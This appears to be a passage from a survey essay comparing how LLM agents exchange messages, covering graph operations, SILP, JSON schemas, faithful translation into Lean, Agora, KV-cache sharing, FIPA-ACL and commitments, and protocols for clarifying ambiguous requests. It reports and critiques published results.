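The search stops after the number of steps specified in the message. Two agents that run it on the same graph get the same answer, whichever models they use. A second operation, `UPDATE`, adds or removes nodes and links.

In one case, a hydraulic press made a grinding noise at 1,200 revolutions per minute, with unsteady pressure and hot oil. When the agents exchanged prose, the diagnostic agent suggested "pump bearing wear or cavitation". The next agent found a repair procedure for each but couldn't tell which applied, so the user got generic advice. When the agents exchanged graph operations instead, the search started from all three symptoms, and the paths from them met at wear in bearing B4521, which has its own repair procedure.

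Ben Khaled and Monticolo compared the formats on 500 synthetic questions, with the same models and the same graph:

| Messages between agents | Correct answers | Tokens in messages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 67% | 2,847 |
| JSON | 74% | 2,134 |
| Graph operations | 90% | 768 |

A single agent with the same graph got 71%, more than the team that wrote in prose. Graph operations led to the correct diagnosis in 18 of 21 real cases from two manufacturers, compared with 11 for prose. On the synthetic questions, JSON closed less than a third of the gap between prose and graph operations, which suggests defined operations matter more than labelled fields. But the researchers built the graph for these questions, and a graph contains exactly the links such operations follow.

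The system also still takes its questions in natural language. A language model reads the user's question, picks out the parts and symptoms, classifies the kind of question and estimates how many steps to search. Other software then matches each name to the most similar node in the graph. If either makes a mistake, the search runs as specified but looks for the wrong thing. One of the three failures on real cases came from a report of "intermittent noise", which was too vague to match reliably, and another from a custom part that the graph didn't contain. Building a graph for a new field takes 200 to 500 hours.

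### One representation, several surface forms

G2CP needs all agents to share a database. *Semantic Interlingua Layer Protocol (SILP)* (Hwang, 2026) proposes an intermediate representation that agents could send inside MCP or A2A messages even if they share nothing else. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The draft is an individual submission, not an IETF standard, and expires in January 2027 unless Hwang renews it.

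A SILP message has one main action, a list of the things it applies to, conditions, and alternatives for when the conditions fail. Software can write the same message in five surface forms, including these two:

```
code     if !rain(t+1): start(hike) else start(cards@indoor)
prose    If not rain at t+1, start hike otherwise start cards at indoor.
```

When software writes out a message in the code form or a JSON form and reads it back, the action, its arguments, the conditions and the alternatives must all be the same. For comparison, Hwang includes three other forms that software cannot convert back to the original message: plain prose, prose inside a JSON field and automatically compressed prose.

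The refund instruction is hard to express in a small vocabulary. SILP recommends 13 verbs, which Hwang chose because each is a single token in six tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for different models. "Refund" and "ask" aren't among them, and the draft rules out "escalate" because it splits into two or three tokens. The nearest recommended verb for "ask a manager" is "notify", which doesn't tell the agent to wait for an answer. The list is only advisory, so two agents could agree to use `!REFUND`, but they would also have to agree on what it covers.

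SILP's execution rules are incomplete as well. A sequence of steps may contain the keyword `parallel`, but the draft defines no behaviour for it and lets receivers reject messages that depend on it. The draft's examples also contain errors that software would catch. The hiking example omits the colon that the grammar requires after `else`, and another example uses the request identifier `e5f6g7h8`, although the schema allows no letters after f.

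### How well models read and write structures

Language models learn mostly from human-written text, which includes far more source code than written-out syntax trees. Dong, Zhao and Harvey (2026) tested whether trees help a model understand a program in *Code vs Serialized AST Inputs for LLM-Based Code Summarization*. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to describe short Python functions in one sentence. One copy received the source code, and the others received the whole syntax tree written out as text in different ways. BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 100, measures how many short runs of words a description shares with one that a person wrote.

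| Input | BLEU-4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 23.48 | 118 |
| Tree with brackets | 23.22 | 659 |
| Tree with numbered nodes | 23.07 | 471 |
| Tree without names or values | 11.75 | 134 |

The full trees did no better than the code and took at least four times as many tokens. Removing the names halved the score. Given the tree without names for a function called `cleanup`, which deletes a file, the model wrote "Removes the directory." The model evidently relied heavily on the words programmers had chosen rather than the program's structure. The test used one small model from 2024, and describing a function is different from carrying out an instruction. Still, the result gives no reason to put trees in a model's context when the source code is available. Trees are more useful to the software that checks or runs the program.

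Writing is a different matter. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared ways for a model to question Joern, a tool that finds patterns in source code, such as a path from a user's input to a database. Joern has its own query language, which few people use and models have rarely seen. In one arrangement, the model wrote the query itself. In another, it filled in a small JSON object and ordinary code built the query. For a request to trace how user input in `processOrder` reaches the database, the object's main fields are:

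```
{"query_type": "data_flow",
 "sink":   {"kind": "call", "name": "execute"},
 "source": {"kind": "parameter", "method": "processOrder"}}
```

The model's task requires knowledge that Java programs usually reach a database by calling `execute`, but no knowledge of Joern's syntax. On 20 tasks, each run three times, the JSON object raised the share of correct results from 43.3% to 58.3% for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 30.0% to 55.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. An agent that could call Joern's functions step by step did worst, with 25.0% correct on Qwen, and used eight times as many tokens as the JSON arrangement.

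Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gained only 3 to 5 points, because 35–47% of their attempts failed to produce a usable object. Constrained decoding could prevent invalid objects but not incorrect ones. For the larger Qwen model, nearly all of the gain came from questions about data flow, for which the schema has fields for the two ends of the path. On questions that combined several kinds of analysis, the two arrangements scored the same. The author wrote the schema and the code behind it by hand to cover the benchmark's tasks, so other kinds of questions would require extending them. Current models are far more capable than these four and may need less help with an unfamiliar query language.

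### When translation changes the meaning

The main objection to all these systems is that a language model, or occasionally a person, first has to translate prose into the structure. If the translation is wrong, every receiver will carry out the wrong instruction exactly as written.

Wang and colleagues prove that COVENANT's lowering from tree to graph preserves paths, meaning that the graph allows exactly the sequences of steps and decisions that the tree allows. Therefore, if the tree allows nothing forbidden, neither does the graph.

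```
paths(graph) = paths(tree)               proved
paths(tree)  ⊆ paths the text permits    assumed
paths(graph) ⊆ paths the text permits    follows from both
```

The middle line covers the step from prose to tree. A language model performs this step, and the researchers say they can't yet guarantee it. The compiler in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) therefore separately checks each translation against its source.

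Mathematics offers a measure of how often this step fails, because researchers already use models to translate theorems from English into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Lean accepts all three as well formed. One is right. Another omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. The third reverses the order of two phrases:

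```
right:  there is an x such that, for every y,  f(y) ≤ f(x)
wrong:  for every y, there is an x such that   f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

The wrong version is true of any function at all, since x can simply be y, and has nothing to do with a maximum.

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one agent's translations of theorems into Lean compiled, but only 57.7% passed a check of their meaning. Across eight systems, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Newer models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. When GPT-5.2 judged two models released after it, a review found that only 4 of its 54 rejections were real translation errors. But theorems are unusually precise, while instructions at work contain phrases like "high-risk cases". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that ambiguous prose may have no single formal equivalent. If a shop never decided whether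 "under 50 dollars" refers to the item or the whole order, no translator can recover the answer from the sentence.

Translating in both directions catches some errors. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that turns a rule into logic, turns the logic back into prose, formalises that prose again, and compares the two formal versions. On 227 rules from Texas transport and wildlife law, those that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. The comparison can still miss an omission that is repeated in both formal versions. If the first translation of the refund instruction omits the manager, the resulting prose will be only "Refund if under 50 dollars", and the second formal version will match the first.

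There is also evidence that independent translations can agree. In *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Emilov (2026) had agents write their own programs from a shared description of a communication protocol. Across three models and four protocols, the separately written programs reproduced the specified behaviour of a handwritten version. The descriptions included material each agent could use to check its program, which the average brief lacks. The result also supports sending a careful description if every receiver can reliably compile it for itself, a different policy from that of COVENANT or SIGIL.

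Choosing between one shared translation and letting each receiver interpret the prose is partly a choice between kinds of error. Suppose ten agents need an instruction, and any single reading of it has a 5% chance of being wrong. If they interpret it independently, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With one shared translation it is 95%, but in the other 5% of cases all ten make the same mistake, and no disagreement reveals it. Copies of the same model tend to misread the same sentences, so the real gap between the two approaches is probably smaller. A shared translation also lets a person inspect one graph before any agent acts on it, and ask the shop what "under 50 dollars" refers to.

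## The case for plain language between capable models

COVENANT and SIGIL both use a language model to translate prose into a structure. But supporters of plain language argue that if models can translate between formats whenever they need to, agents can cooperate without first agreeing on a schema.

### Models as translators

The fullest statement of this argument is by Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, a position paper that first appeared in June 2025. Programmers traditionally write the adapters between systems by hand. Marro and Torr argue that a model can now write one on demand. Suppose a shop and a warehouse record the same order differently:

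```
shop        {"order": 118, "arrive_by": "2027-04-03"}
warehouse   {"ref": "118", "latest_delivery": "03.04.2027"}
```

A model that reads both systems' documentation can work out that `arrive_by` and `latest_delivery` mean the same thing, and that the warehouse writes dates with the day first. It can then write a short program to convert the orders, so later orders don't need a model. If each adapter takes a few prompts instead of weeks of engineering, the number of adapters a network needs matters much less.

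The argument also covers services that offer no interface for software, because agents can read web pages, fill in forms and click buttons as a person would. On WebArena, which tests such tasks, agents' scores rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. Marro and Torr conclude that companies will find it hard to lock in customers by keeping their systems closed, because an agent can get a customer's data out through the ordinary website.

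They also describe how this can go wrong. A model can match the wrong fields or leave one out, corrupting data without any error message. If the warehouse's only date field were `ship_date`, a model might copy the arrival date into it, and the warehouse would ship every parcel on the day it was due to arrive. An adapter can also stop working when either service changes its format. Customers who no longer depend on one service may come to depend on the company that supplies their agents.

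Critics of improvised translation prefer ontologies, which formally define a field's terms and how they relate. Marro and Torr reply that ontologies take experts a long time to write and that few organisations have adopted them. They would use ontologies where they exist and let models fill the gaps. They also support open protocols such as MCP and A2A, and want services to publish plain-text notes on the unwritten rules behind each operation. Their paper doesn't measure how often model-written adapters are wrong.

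### Agora: prose first, routines later

Prose is flexible but takes a lot of compute, because a model has to read and write every message. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues proposed a mixed design called Agora in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), before MCP and A2A existed in their present form. Because no single format is versatile, efficient and easy to adopt all at once, Agora has agents switch formats according to how often they need an exchange.

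Agora relies on protocol documents, each a plain-text description of one kind of exchange that contains everything an agent needs to take part. Agents identify a document by its hash, a short string computed from the text. Changing the text changes the hash, so two agents that cite the same hash are referring to the same document, and no central body has to assign names.

A message contains a document's hash, the message content, and a list of places to download the document. If the receiver already has a program for that document, it runs the program without calling a model. Otherwise, its model reads the document and follows it to answer. If similar requests keep arriving, the model can write a program to handle them. The agents use prose if the program fails or if they need an exchange only once.

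In a demonstration, an agent that managed guided tours in London asked a weather agent for forecasts. At first they wrote in full sentences. They then negotiated a document under which the tour agent sends a location and a date:

```
{"location": "London, UK", "date": "2024-09-27"}
```

The weather agent replied with the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres, and one of the words "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". The agents settled the units themselves, and each wrote a program for its own side. Negotiating and programming cost $0.043, while a prose exchange cost $0.020 on average, so the routine paid for itself at the third request.

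In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and hotel rooms. The requests cost $36.23 in prose and $7.67 with Agora. The saving depends on repetition, and here some assistants sent far more requests than others. The comparison covered cost, but not how often each network handled a request correctly. A shared hash guarantees only that both agents have the same text. Each agent's model still has to interpret that text, and could write a faulty program.

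Later work has continued to explore the idea, although Marro and Torr now name MCP and A2A as the two prominent proposals for connecting agents. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) analyses Agora alongside them. Emilov, whose agents wrote matching programs from a shared description, applied a similar idea to upgrades. Changing a protocol normally means installing new code on every machine that uses it, but agents might write the new code themselves from a revised description.

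### Policies in prose and in JSON

Models might also follow instructions better in prose. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested this with a filter that checks what programmers type before it reaches a coding agent. A model decides whether to stop each prompt, using a 106-line policy that lists kinds of sensitive content, rules for decisions and 12 examples. The researchers put the same content into JSON and ran both versions on 927 prompts with the same model, which has 20 billion parameters:

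| Policy | Accuracy | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 96.8% | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| JSON | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| One-line instruction | 64.6% | 60.1% | 1.6% |

The prose policy was 6.1 points more accurate but stopped more than twice as many harmless prompts. Park and colleagues suggest that models learn mainly from prose and may treat JSON as data instead of instructions. They also think prose conveys intent better, through phrases such as "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical". The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

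The JSON figures are also inconsistent. The test had 368 sensitive prompts and 559 harmless ones, so the last two columns imply these errors:

```
prose   13 missed + 17 wrongly stopped = 30 errors   accuracy 96.8%
JSON    27 missed +  7 wrongly stopped = 34 errors   accuracy 96.3%
```

An accuracy of 90.7% would mean 86 errors, and the paper doesn't account for the other 52. If the last two columns are right, the advantage of prose shrinks to about 0.4 points.

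Even if the larger figure is right, it comes from testing one fairly small model on synthetic prompts. The researchers had refined the wording of the prose policy before the comparison, which may have favoured it. The policy also told the model to reply in JSON, so the better system combined prose instructions with a structured answer. About 10% of those answers weren't valid JSON and needed a more lenient parser.

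### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Typed messages may also make models reason less well, because they have to fill in a schema. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% on school mathematics problems in ordinary text but 49.3% when its instructions specified a JSON schema. The paper found one cause in a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, where the model in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reason. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that follows the answer can't improve it. On tasks that only required choosing a category, JSON often did as well as prose or better.

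That November, .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the two conditions had different prompts. One of the JSON prompts contained the instruction to "use the tool" but no tool name, mention of JSON or list of fields. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks when it had to follow an enforced structure, including 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle. Kurt also found that software can easily misread answers in prose. On one set of the original replies, the model scored 35% with a strict search pattern but 61% with a more flexible one, because the strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E" for ESSE.

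Later studies separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking alone lowered the scores of six open-weight models by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when software forced it to write XML, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder.

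Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, explain why masking need not do harm. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. At each step t, let Z_t be the total probability it gives to the tokens the mask allows. The mask divides the probability of each allowed token by Z_t, so over a whole answer:

```
P(correct answer with mask) = P(correct answer) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)
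```

If the schema allows the correct answer, the mask can't make that answer less likely, because no Z_t exceeds 1. In the earlier `urgent` example, the mask helps if the correct answer is `true` but rules it out if it is `unclear`. In tests on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat free output when both used the same prompt and expected format. The proof takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't show that a model reasons equally well inside a JSON field.

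Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested that with a demanding schema, which had fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer:

| Model and test | Ordinary text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard mathematics | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard mathematics | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, hard mathematics | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, AIME competition problems | 96.2% | 91.0% |

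Haiku lost points largely because it reached the length limit before finishing. The length limit and the heavier schema probably explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Their mathematics schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field. Opus's drop was 7 answers out of 133. The worst result came from GPT-4o-mini when the software forced it to reply with a tool call. It wrote the arguments without reasoning first, and its score fell from 60% to 10%.

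The studies largely agree that the remedy is to let the model reason in prose and fill in the fields afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues used a second call to the model for the formatting, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) do both in one call, using a special token to switch the constraints on once the model has finished reasoning. Since an agent can reason in prose and still send a typed message, the effect on reasoning is little reason to avoid typed messages, but it is a good reason not to make a model do all its reasoning inside them.

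### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Some researchers make the opposite criticism of plain language, that text of any kind loses too much. A model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, and *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes writing as a function from these internal states to text. Many states produce the same text, so the receiver can't work out which state the sender was in. An order agent that is certain of a deadline and one that is guessing may both write "Deadline: 3 April".

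Zhou and colleagues argue that such losses accumulate over many messages. They measure a loss as the distance between the sender's state and the state the receiver reconstructs. But much of that distance may not affect what the receiver does. The sender can also state the important part in words, for example by adding "I'm not sure of the month".

The main alternative to text uses the key-value cache. As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a key and a value for every token, both of them lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and combines the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better:

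```
result = softmax(query · keys / √d) × values
```

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The cache stores the keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) passes this cache from one agent to another. When agent A finishes, its cache covers everything it has read and written. At every layer, the software appends A's keys and values to those for agent B's system prompt. Keys also encode each token's position, so if B's prompt has 200 tokens, the software renumbers A's first token as 201. B then continues as if it had already processed A's text.

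To compare the cache with text, the researchers had one copy of the small model Qwen3-8B continue another's work on 100 mathematics problems. They inserted sentences from unrelated problems as noise:

| Unrelated sentences | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with text | 100% | 91% | 73% | 47% | 40% |
| Correct with cache | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 77% |

Their full system also used about a quarter to a third as many tokens as systems whose agents exchange text. The gap in the noise test is surprising because the method assumes that continuing from a cache is roughly the same as reading the corresponding text. One possible reason is that A's cache also covers A's own input, which a text message would leave out.

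A higher score doesn't prove that the sender's thoughts reached the receiver. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in an existing system, LatentMAS, by giving the receiver the cache from a different problem. They found that a cache can carry facts. When only the sender had seen the necessary facts, such as which invented name went with which invented word, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache. With a cache that lacked the answer, it scored 23–25%, about what guessing among four options would give. But on standard mathematics and science tests, which the receiver could attempt alone, scores with the wrong problem's cache were within 2.8 points of scores with the right one. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while swapping it lowered the score by only 0.4, so most of the benefit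 there came from having a normal cache, whatever problem it was about.

This kind of exchange requires software that can read and overwrite the numbers inside both models, but companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text. Jin and colleagues also use the same model for every agent, because another model's layers would assign different meanings to the same numbers. A trained adapter can translate between two models. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes a 13-megabyte adapter that was 8.5 times faster than text in early experiments. But when Cheng and colleagues tested the published adapter for another system, Cache-to-Cache, they detected no transfer of the facts the receiver needed. For now, the method best suits copies of one open model under one organisation's control, whereas a shop and a warehouse that use different models can exchange text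 immediately.

People can't read a cache either. If a parcel leaves late, an investigator can read the order agent's prose message, but a cache contains only numbers, which no validator can check for a missing deadline. A wrong cache can still change what the receiver does. In their test with private facts, Cheng and colleagues swapped the caches, and about 64% of the receiver's answers followed the wrong list. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to reveal whether someone has altered a cache on its way between agents, but the watermark would not tell a person what the cache means.

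## The case for building shared meaning into the protocol

The receiver can misread a message in any format without either side noticing. People guard against this by asking what a word covers and repeating back what they have understood. Some researchers want protocols to require the same of agents. The agents would agree on a vocabulary before exchanging tasks, ask about anything that doesn't fit it, and confirm the answer before acting. The idea predates language models, as researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages as well as their format.

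### Labelled acts and named vocabularies

The words "the door is open" can be part of a report, a request or a promise. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, use this example to explain why early agent languages labelled each message with the act it performed. KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme, used labels such as `tell` for passing on a fact. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, later published its own agent communication language, FIPA-ACL. The standard for its labels, FIPA (2002), defines 22 acts, including `inform`, `request`, `agree` and `refuse`.

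In one of the standard's examples, an agent answers a question about British politics. In simplified form, the reply is:

```
(inform
   :sender       agent j
   :receiver     agent i
   :in-reply-to  query0
   :ontology     world-politics
   :content      UKPrimeMinister = "Tony Blair")
```

The `ontology` field names the formal vocabulary that defines `UKPrimeMinister`, so neither agent has to guess what the term covers. The label `inform` has a definition too. For a sender s, a receiver r and a statement φ, it amounts to:

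```
before sending    B(s, φ)  and not  B(s, Bif(r, φ) or Uif(r, φ))
intended effect   B(r, φ)
```

B(s, φ) means that the sender s believes φ. Bif(r, φ) means that the receiver r believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif(r, φ) means that r leans towards one of them without being sure. An agent may therefore inform another of φ only if it believes φ and doesn't think the other already has a view on it. The sender can't guarantee that the receiver will come to believe φ, because the receiver may not trust the sender.

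Developers could leave out any of the acts except `not-understood`. A receiver sends it to report that it couldn't make sense of a message and has done nothing in response, and includes a reason, such as an ontology it doesn't recognise. This deals with unfamiliar terms, but an agent that knows the word "deadline" and wrongly takes it to mean dispatch has no reason to send `not-understood`.

### Beliefs and commitments

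Suppose a warehouse agent informs a shop that a parcel has left, but the parcel is still on the shelf. Under FIPA's definition, the warehouse agent followed the standard if it believed the parcel had left and broke it otherwise. The shop can't tell which, because it sees only the message. The standard assumes that agents are sincere and doesn't cover cases where they aren't. That may suit agents built by one team, but not agents built by companies with competing interests.

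*Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) sets out the positions of nine researchers. All nine held that meaning in open systems must rest on social facts that others can observe and that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for such systems, though they disagreed about much else.

The main alternative defines a message by the commitment it creates. Singh (1999) gave this approach a formal basis in temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. A commitment specifies who owes what to whom, and on what condition:

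```
C(debtor,    creditor,  condition,  result)
C(warehouse, shop,      shop pays,  parcel arrives by 3 April)
```

If the shop pays and the parcel doesn't arrive by 3 April, the warehouse has broken its commitment, whatever its agent believed. Anyone with a record of the payment and the delivery can check this.

The nine researchers also disagreed about how much commitments explain. Dignum argued that commitments don't determine how agents behave unless some institution enforces them. Chopra replied that a commitment only has to settle what counts as a breach, and that the penalty is a separate matter. Jones and Artikis objected that stating a fact isn't a kind of promise. In their view, a statement ought to be true in roughly the way meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, an expectation that puts nobody under an obligation. Commitments also pose a practical difficulty, because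 when messages cross in transit, a customer may conclude that a merchant is committed while the merchant concludes that it isn't.

Commitments also leave part of the original problem unsolved, because the warehouse and the shop still need a shared definition of "arrives" to agree on whether the warehouse kept its commitment.

### Why the definitions went largely unused

Many developers did adopt FIPA's message format. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, has message types based on FIPA's acts. *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE* (Bergenti, Caire and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey that places JADE among the most widely used tools of its kind, with users in industry. But JADE doesn't implement the conditions on beliefs, so a programmer can send `inform` without any check on what the sender believes. Chopra and colleagues suspect that such conditions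 were too hard to implement. A later add-on for JADE checks some of the meaning, for example by rejecting an `inform` message whose content is an action instead of a statement.

The acts were also too general. A price quote on a stock market may report the last trade, while in a shop it is a firm offer, and a label like `inform` doesn't capture the difference. Chopra and Singh found that developers added their own meanings to the standard acts without documenting them. Singh concluded that researchers should stop looking for one universal set of acts and help each community of users define and maintain its own.

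The vocabularies had similar gaps. Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, points out that FIPA gave each message a field for naming an ontology but never specified how to write one. There was also no common model connecting the parts of a message, which made it harder for software to check that a `request` contained an action to perform.

Researchers still disagree about whether to try again to build shared meaning into protocols. In a discussion on a W3C mailing list, Chopra (2025) called the meanings that FIPA and KQML gave their messages "ill-conceived", but maintained that formal representations work better than natural language between agents. Another participant, Lorenzo Moriondo, thought the main obstacle was getting people to agree on a formal language, since any such language is one arbitrary choice among many. Persuading most of an industry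 to adopt one may take too much effort, whereas everyone already has natural language.

### What current protocols provide

In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues scored 18 protocols on three criteria about meaning. Clarification is a defined way to ask about an ambiguous request. Context alignment means keeping both agents' background the same, including their terms, units and earlier decisions. Verification means checking that a plan or result meets the request, for example by testing conditions that must hold before and after each step.

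Only three protocols had explicit support for clarification: A2A, Agora and PXP. Eight explicitly supported context alignment, and fewer than a third explicitly supported verification. The scores for five of the protocols show the range:

| Protocol | Clarification | Context alignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| ANP | little or none | explicit | explicit |
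| A2A | explicit | explicit | partial |
| Agora | explicit | explicit | explicit |
| PXP | explicit | explicit | explicit |

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) links the terms in its messages to public vocabularies on the web. In the Predict and Explain Protocol (PXP), each message contains a prediction and the reasons for it. The receiver compares both with its own and replies with a label, such as RATIFY if it agrees or REFUTE if it can follow the reasoning but disagrees with it.

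These scores are judgements about specifications, not test results. Yuan and colleagues say that A2A explicitly supports clarification, but elsewhere that it doesn't specify how agents should negotiate meaning. Both statements are defensible, because A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for input, but the agent has to recognise when it needs to ask. The version of MCP released in July, after the survey, has a comparable reply, `input_required`, so giving MCP the lowest score for clarification now looks harsh. PXP was designed for conversations between a person and a language model, so only A2A and Agora have full marks for clarification between agents.

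Yuan and colleagues argue that when a protocol lacks these mechanisms, developers compensate with prompts and with the adapters and wrappers they write around an agent. A bank might explain in its agent's prompt what counts as a "non-performing loan". Another bank's agent doesn't receive that prompt, so it may apply a different definition to the same loan. If the first bank changes its definition, somebody has to find every prompt that contains the old one. These workarounds resemble the undocumented layers that developers once added to FIPA's acts. But the survey doesn't measure how much this work costs or how often it fails.

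### A layer for meaning

Engineers describe the internet as a stack of layers, each relying on the one below, from cables at the bottom to web requests at the top. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues at Cisco (2025) propose two more in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. Layer 8 would standardise how agents communicate, including the message envelope, acts such as REQUEST and INFORM, and patterns such as one agent publishing to many. The researchers think A2A and MCP already supply much of Layer 8. Layer 9 would establish what the content means.

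Two agents would begin with a handshake to choose a shared context, a machine-readable definition of the tasks and terms in a field. Agent A lists the contexts it supports, such as travel version 2.1 and supply chain version 1.0. Agent B selects one that it also supports, and A locks the choice. From then on, software checks every message's content against that version. The agents can store the agreement and reuse it.

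A travel context might define a `bookFlight` task with required fields for the origin, destination and date. Suppose agent A needs "a flight to New York for next Tuesday from LAX". Layer 9 enters LAX as the origin and 4 November 2025 as the date. It finds that "New York" could mean more than one airport, so it sends agent B a query that names the destination field and the unclear value. If the agents meet a term that the context doesn't define, they can negotiate a meaning and add it to the context.

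As with a shared document in Agora, the agents' models may still apply the locked definitions differently. The proposal also leaves open who would write the contexts and approve additions. If two agents add their own definition of a term to version 2.1 of the travel context, their copy no longer matches anyone else's. Fleming and colleagues haven't tested the handshake or the voting procedures that layer 9 would use to help large groups of agents agree.

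### A flight to Springfield

Yuan and colleagues use the request for a flight to Springfield to show how a misunderstanding could be repaired. Suppose a customer's assistant agent passes the request to an airline's booking agent:

| Step | What happens | What a protocol could require |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The request gives the destination as "Springfield" | An airport code, or a mark that the destination is unresolved |
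| Question | The booking agent asks which Springfield | The name of the field, the possible readings, and no purchase before the answer |
| Answer | The assistant replies "Springfield, Illinois" | A reference to the question, and the source of the answer |
| Confirmation | The booking agent describes the flight it will buy | The exact values, and approval before payment |

A field that accepts only airport codes would reject "Springfield". The assistant might then guess SPI, the code for Springfield, Illinois, unless it could mark the field as unresolved.

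A good question lists the readings the booking agent has considered, but also allows other answers. The human travel agent in the survey asks only about Illinois and Massachusetts, although Springfield, Missouri, has an airport too. The protocol can also forbid the booking agent from buying anything until the question is answered.

If the customer never named a state, the assistant may not know the answer and should ask the customer. A protocol could require the assistant to record whether the answer came from the customer, from stored data such as an address, or from its own inference, so that the booking agent can recognise a guess.

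Finally, the booking agent describes what it is about to do, such as buying a seat to SPI on 3 April for $240, so the assistant can catch any mistake before the purchase. The closest FIPA act is `agree`, which restates the requested action and tells the other agent that the sender intends to carry it out. Despite its name, `confirm` doesn't fit, because an agent uses it to tell an uncertain receiver that something is true. Nor does `inform`, if the booking agent only repeats what the assistant has just told it. After this step, both agents can record which Springfield they mean, so they don't have to settle it again if a later request involves a hotel there.

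### Whether agents ask, and whether it helps

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Fleming and colleagues tested three ways of handling unclear requests. A model could guess, decide for itself whether to ask a question, or check the request against a schema and ask about any field that remained unclear. The researchers used 1,172 ambiguous factual questions and 57 flight bookings in which the customer hadn't settled on one of eight airlines. These are the percentages of correct results:

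| Task and model | Guess | Model decides whether to ask | Schema check, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Factual questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight bookings, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

The number of model calls shows how often the models noticed that they should ask for clarification. When Sonnet decided for itself whether to ask, it averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous factual question. Asking takes at least one extra call, so Sonnet asked for clarification on no more than one in ten of these questions. Gemma averaged 1.31 calls on ambiguous questions and 1.24 on clear ones, so it asked almost as often when there was nothing to clarify.

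With the schema, both models asked about almost every ambiguous factual question and hardly any clear ones. The schema listed possible readings, which made the ambiguity much easier to see. In a further test on 300 questions, Sonnet followed the same procedure without the list and asked about clear and ambiguous questions alike. It scored 35% on the ambiguous ones, compared with 51% with the list and 33% for guessing. Removing the list made no difference on flight bookings, since a model can see that a customer hasn't chosen an airline without knowing the names of all eight airlines.

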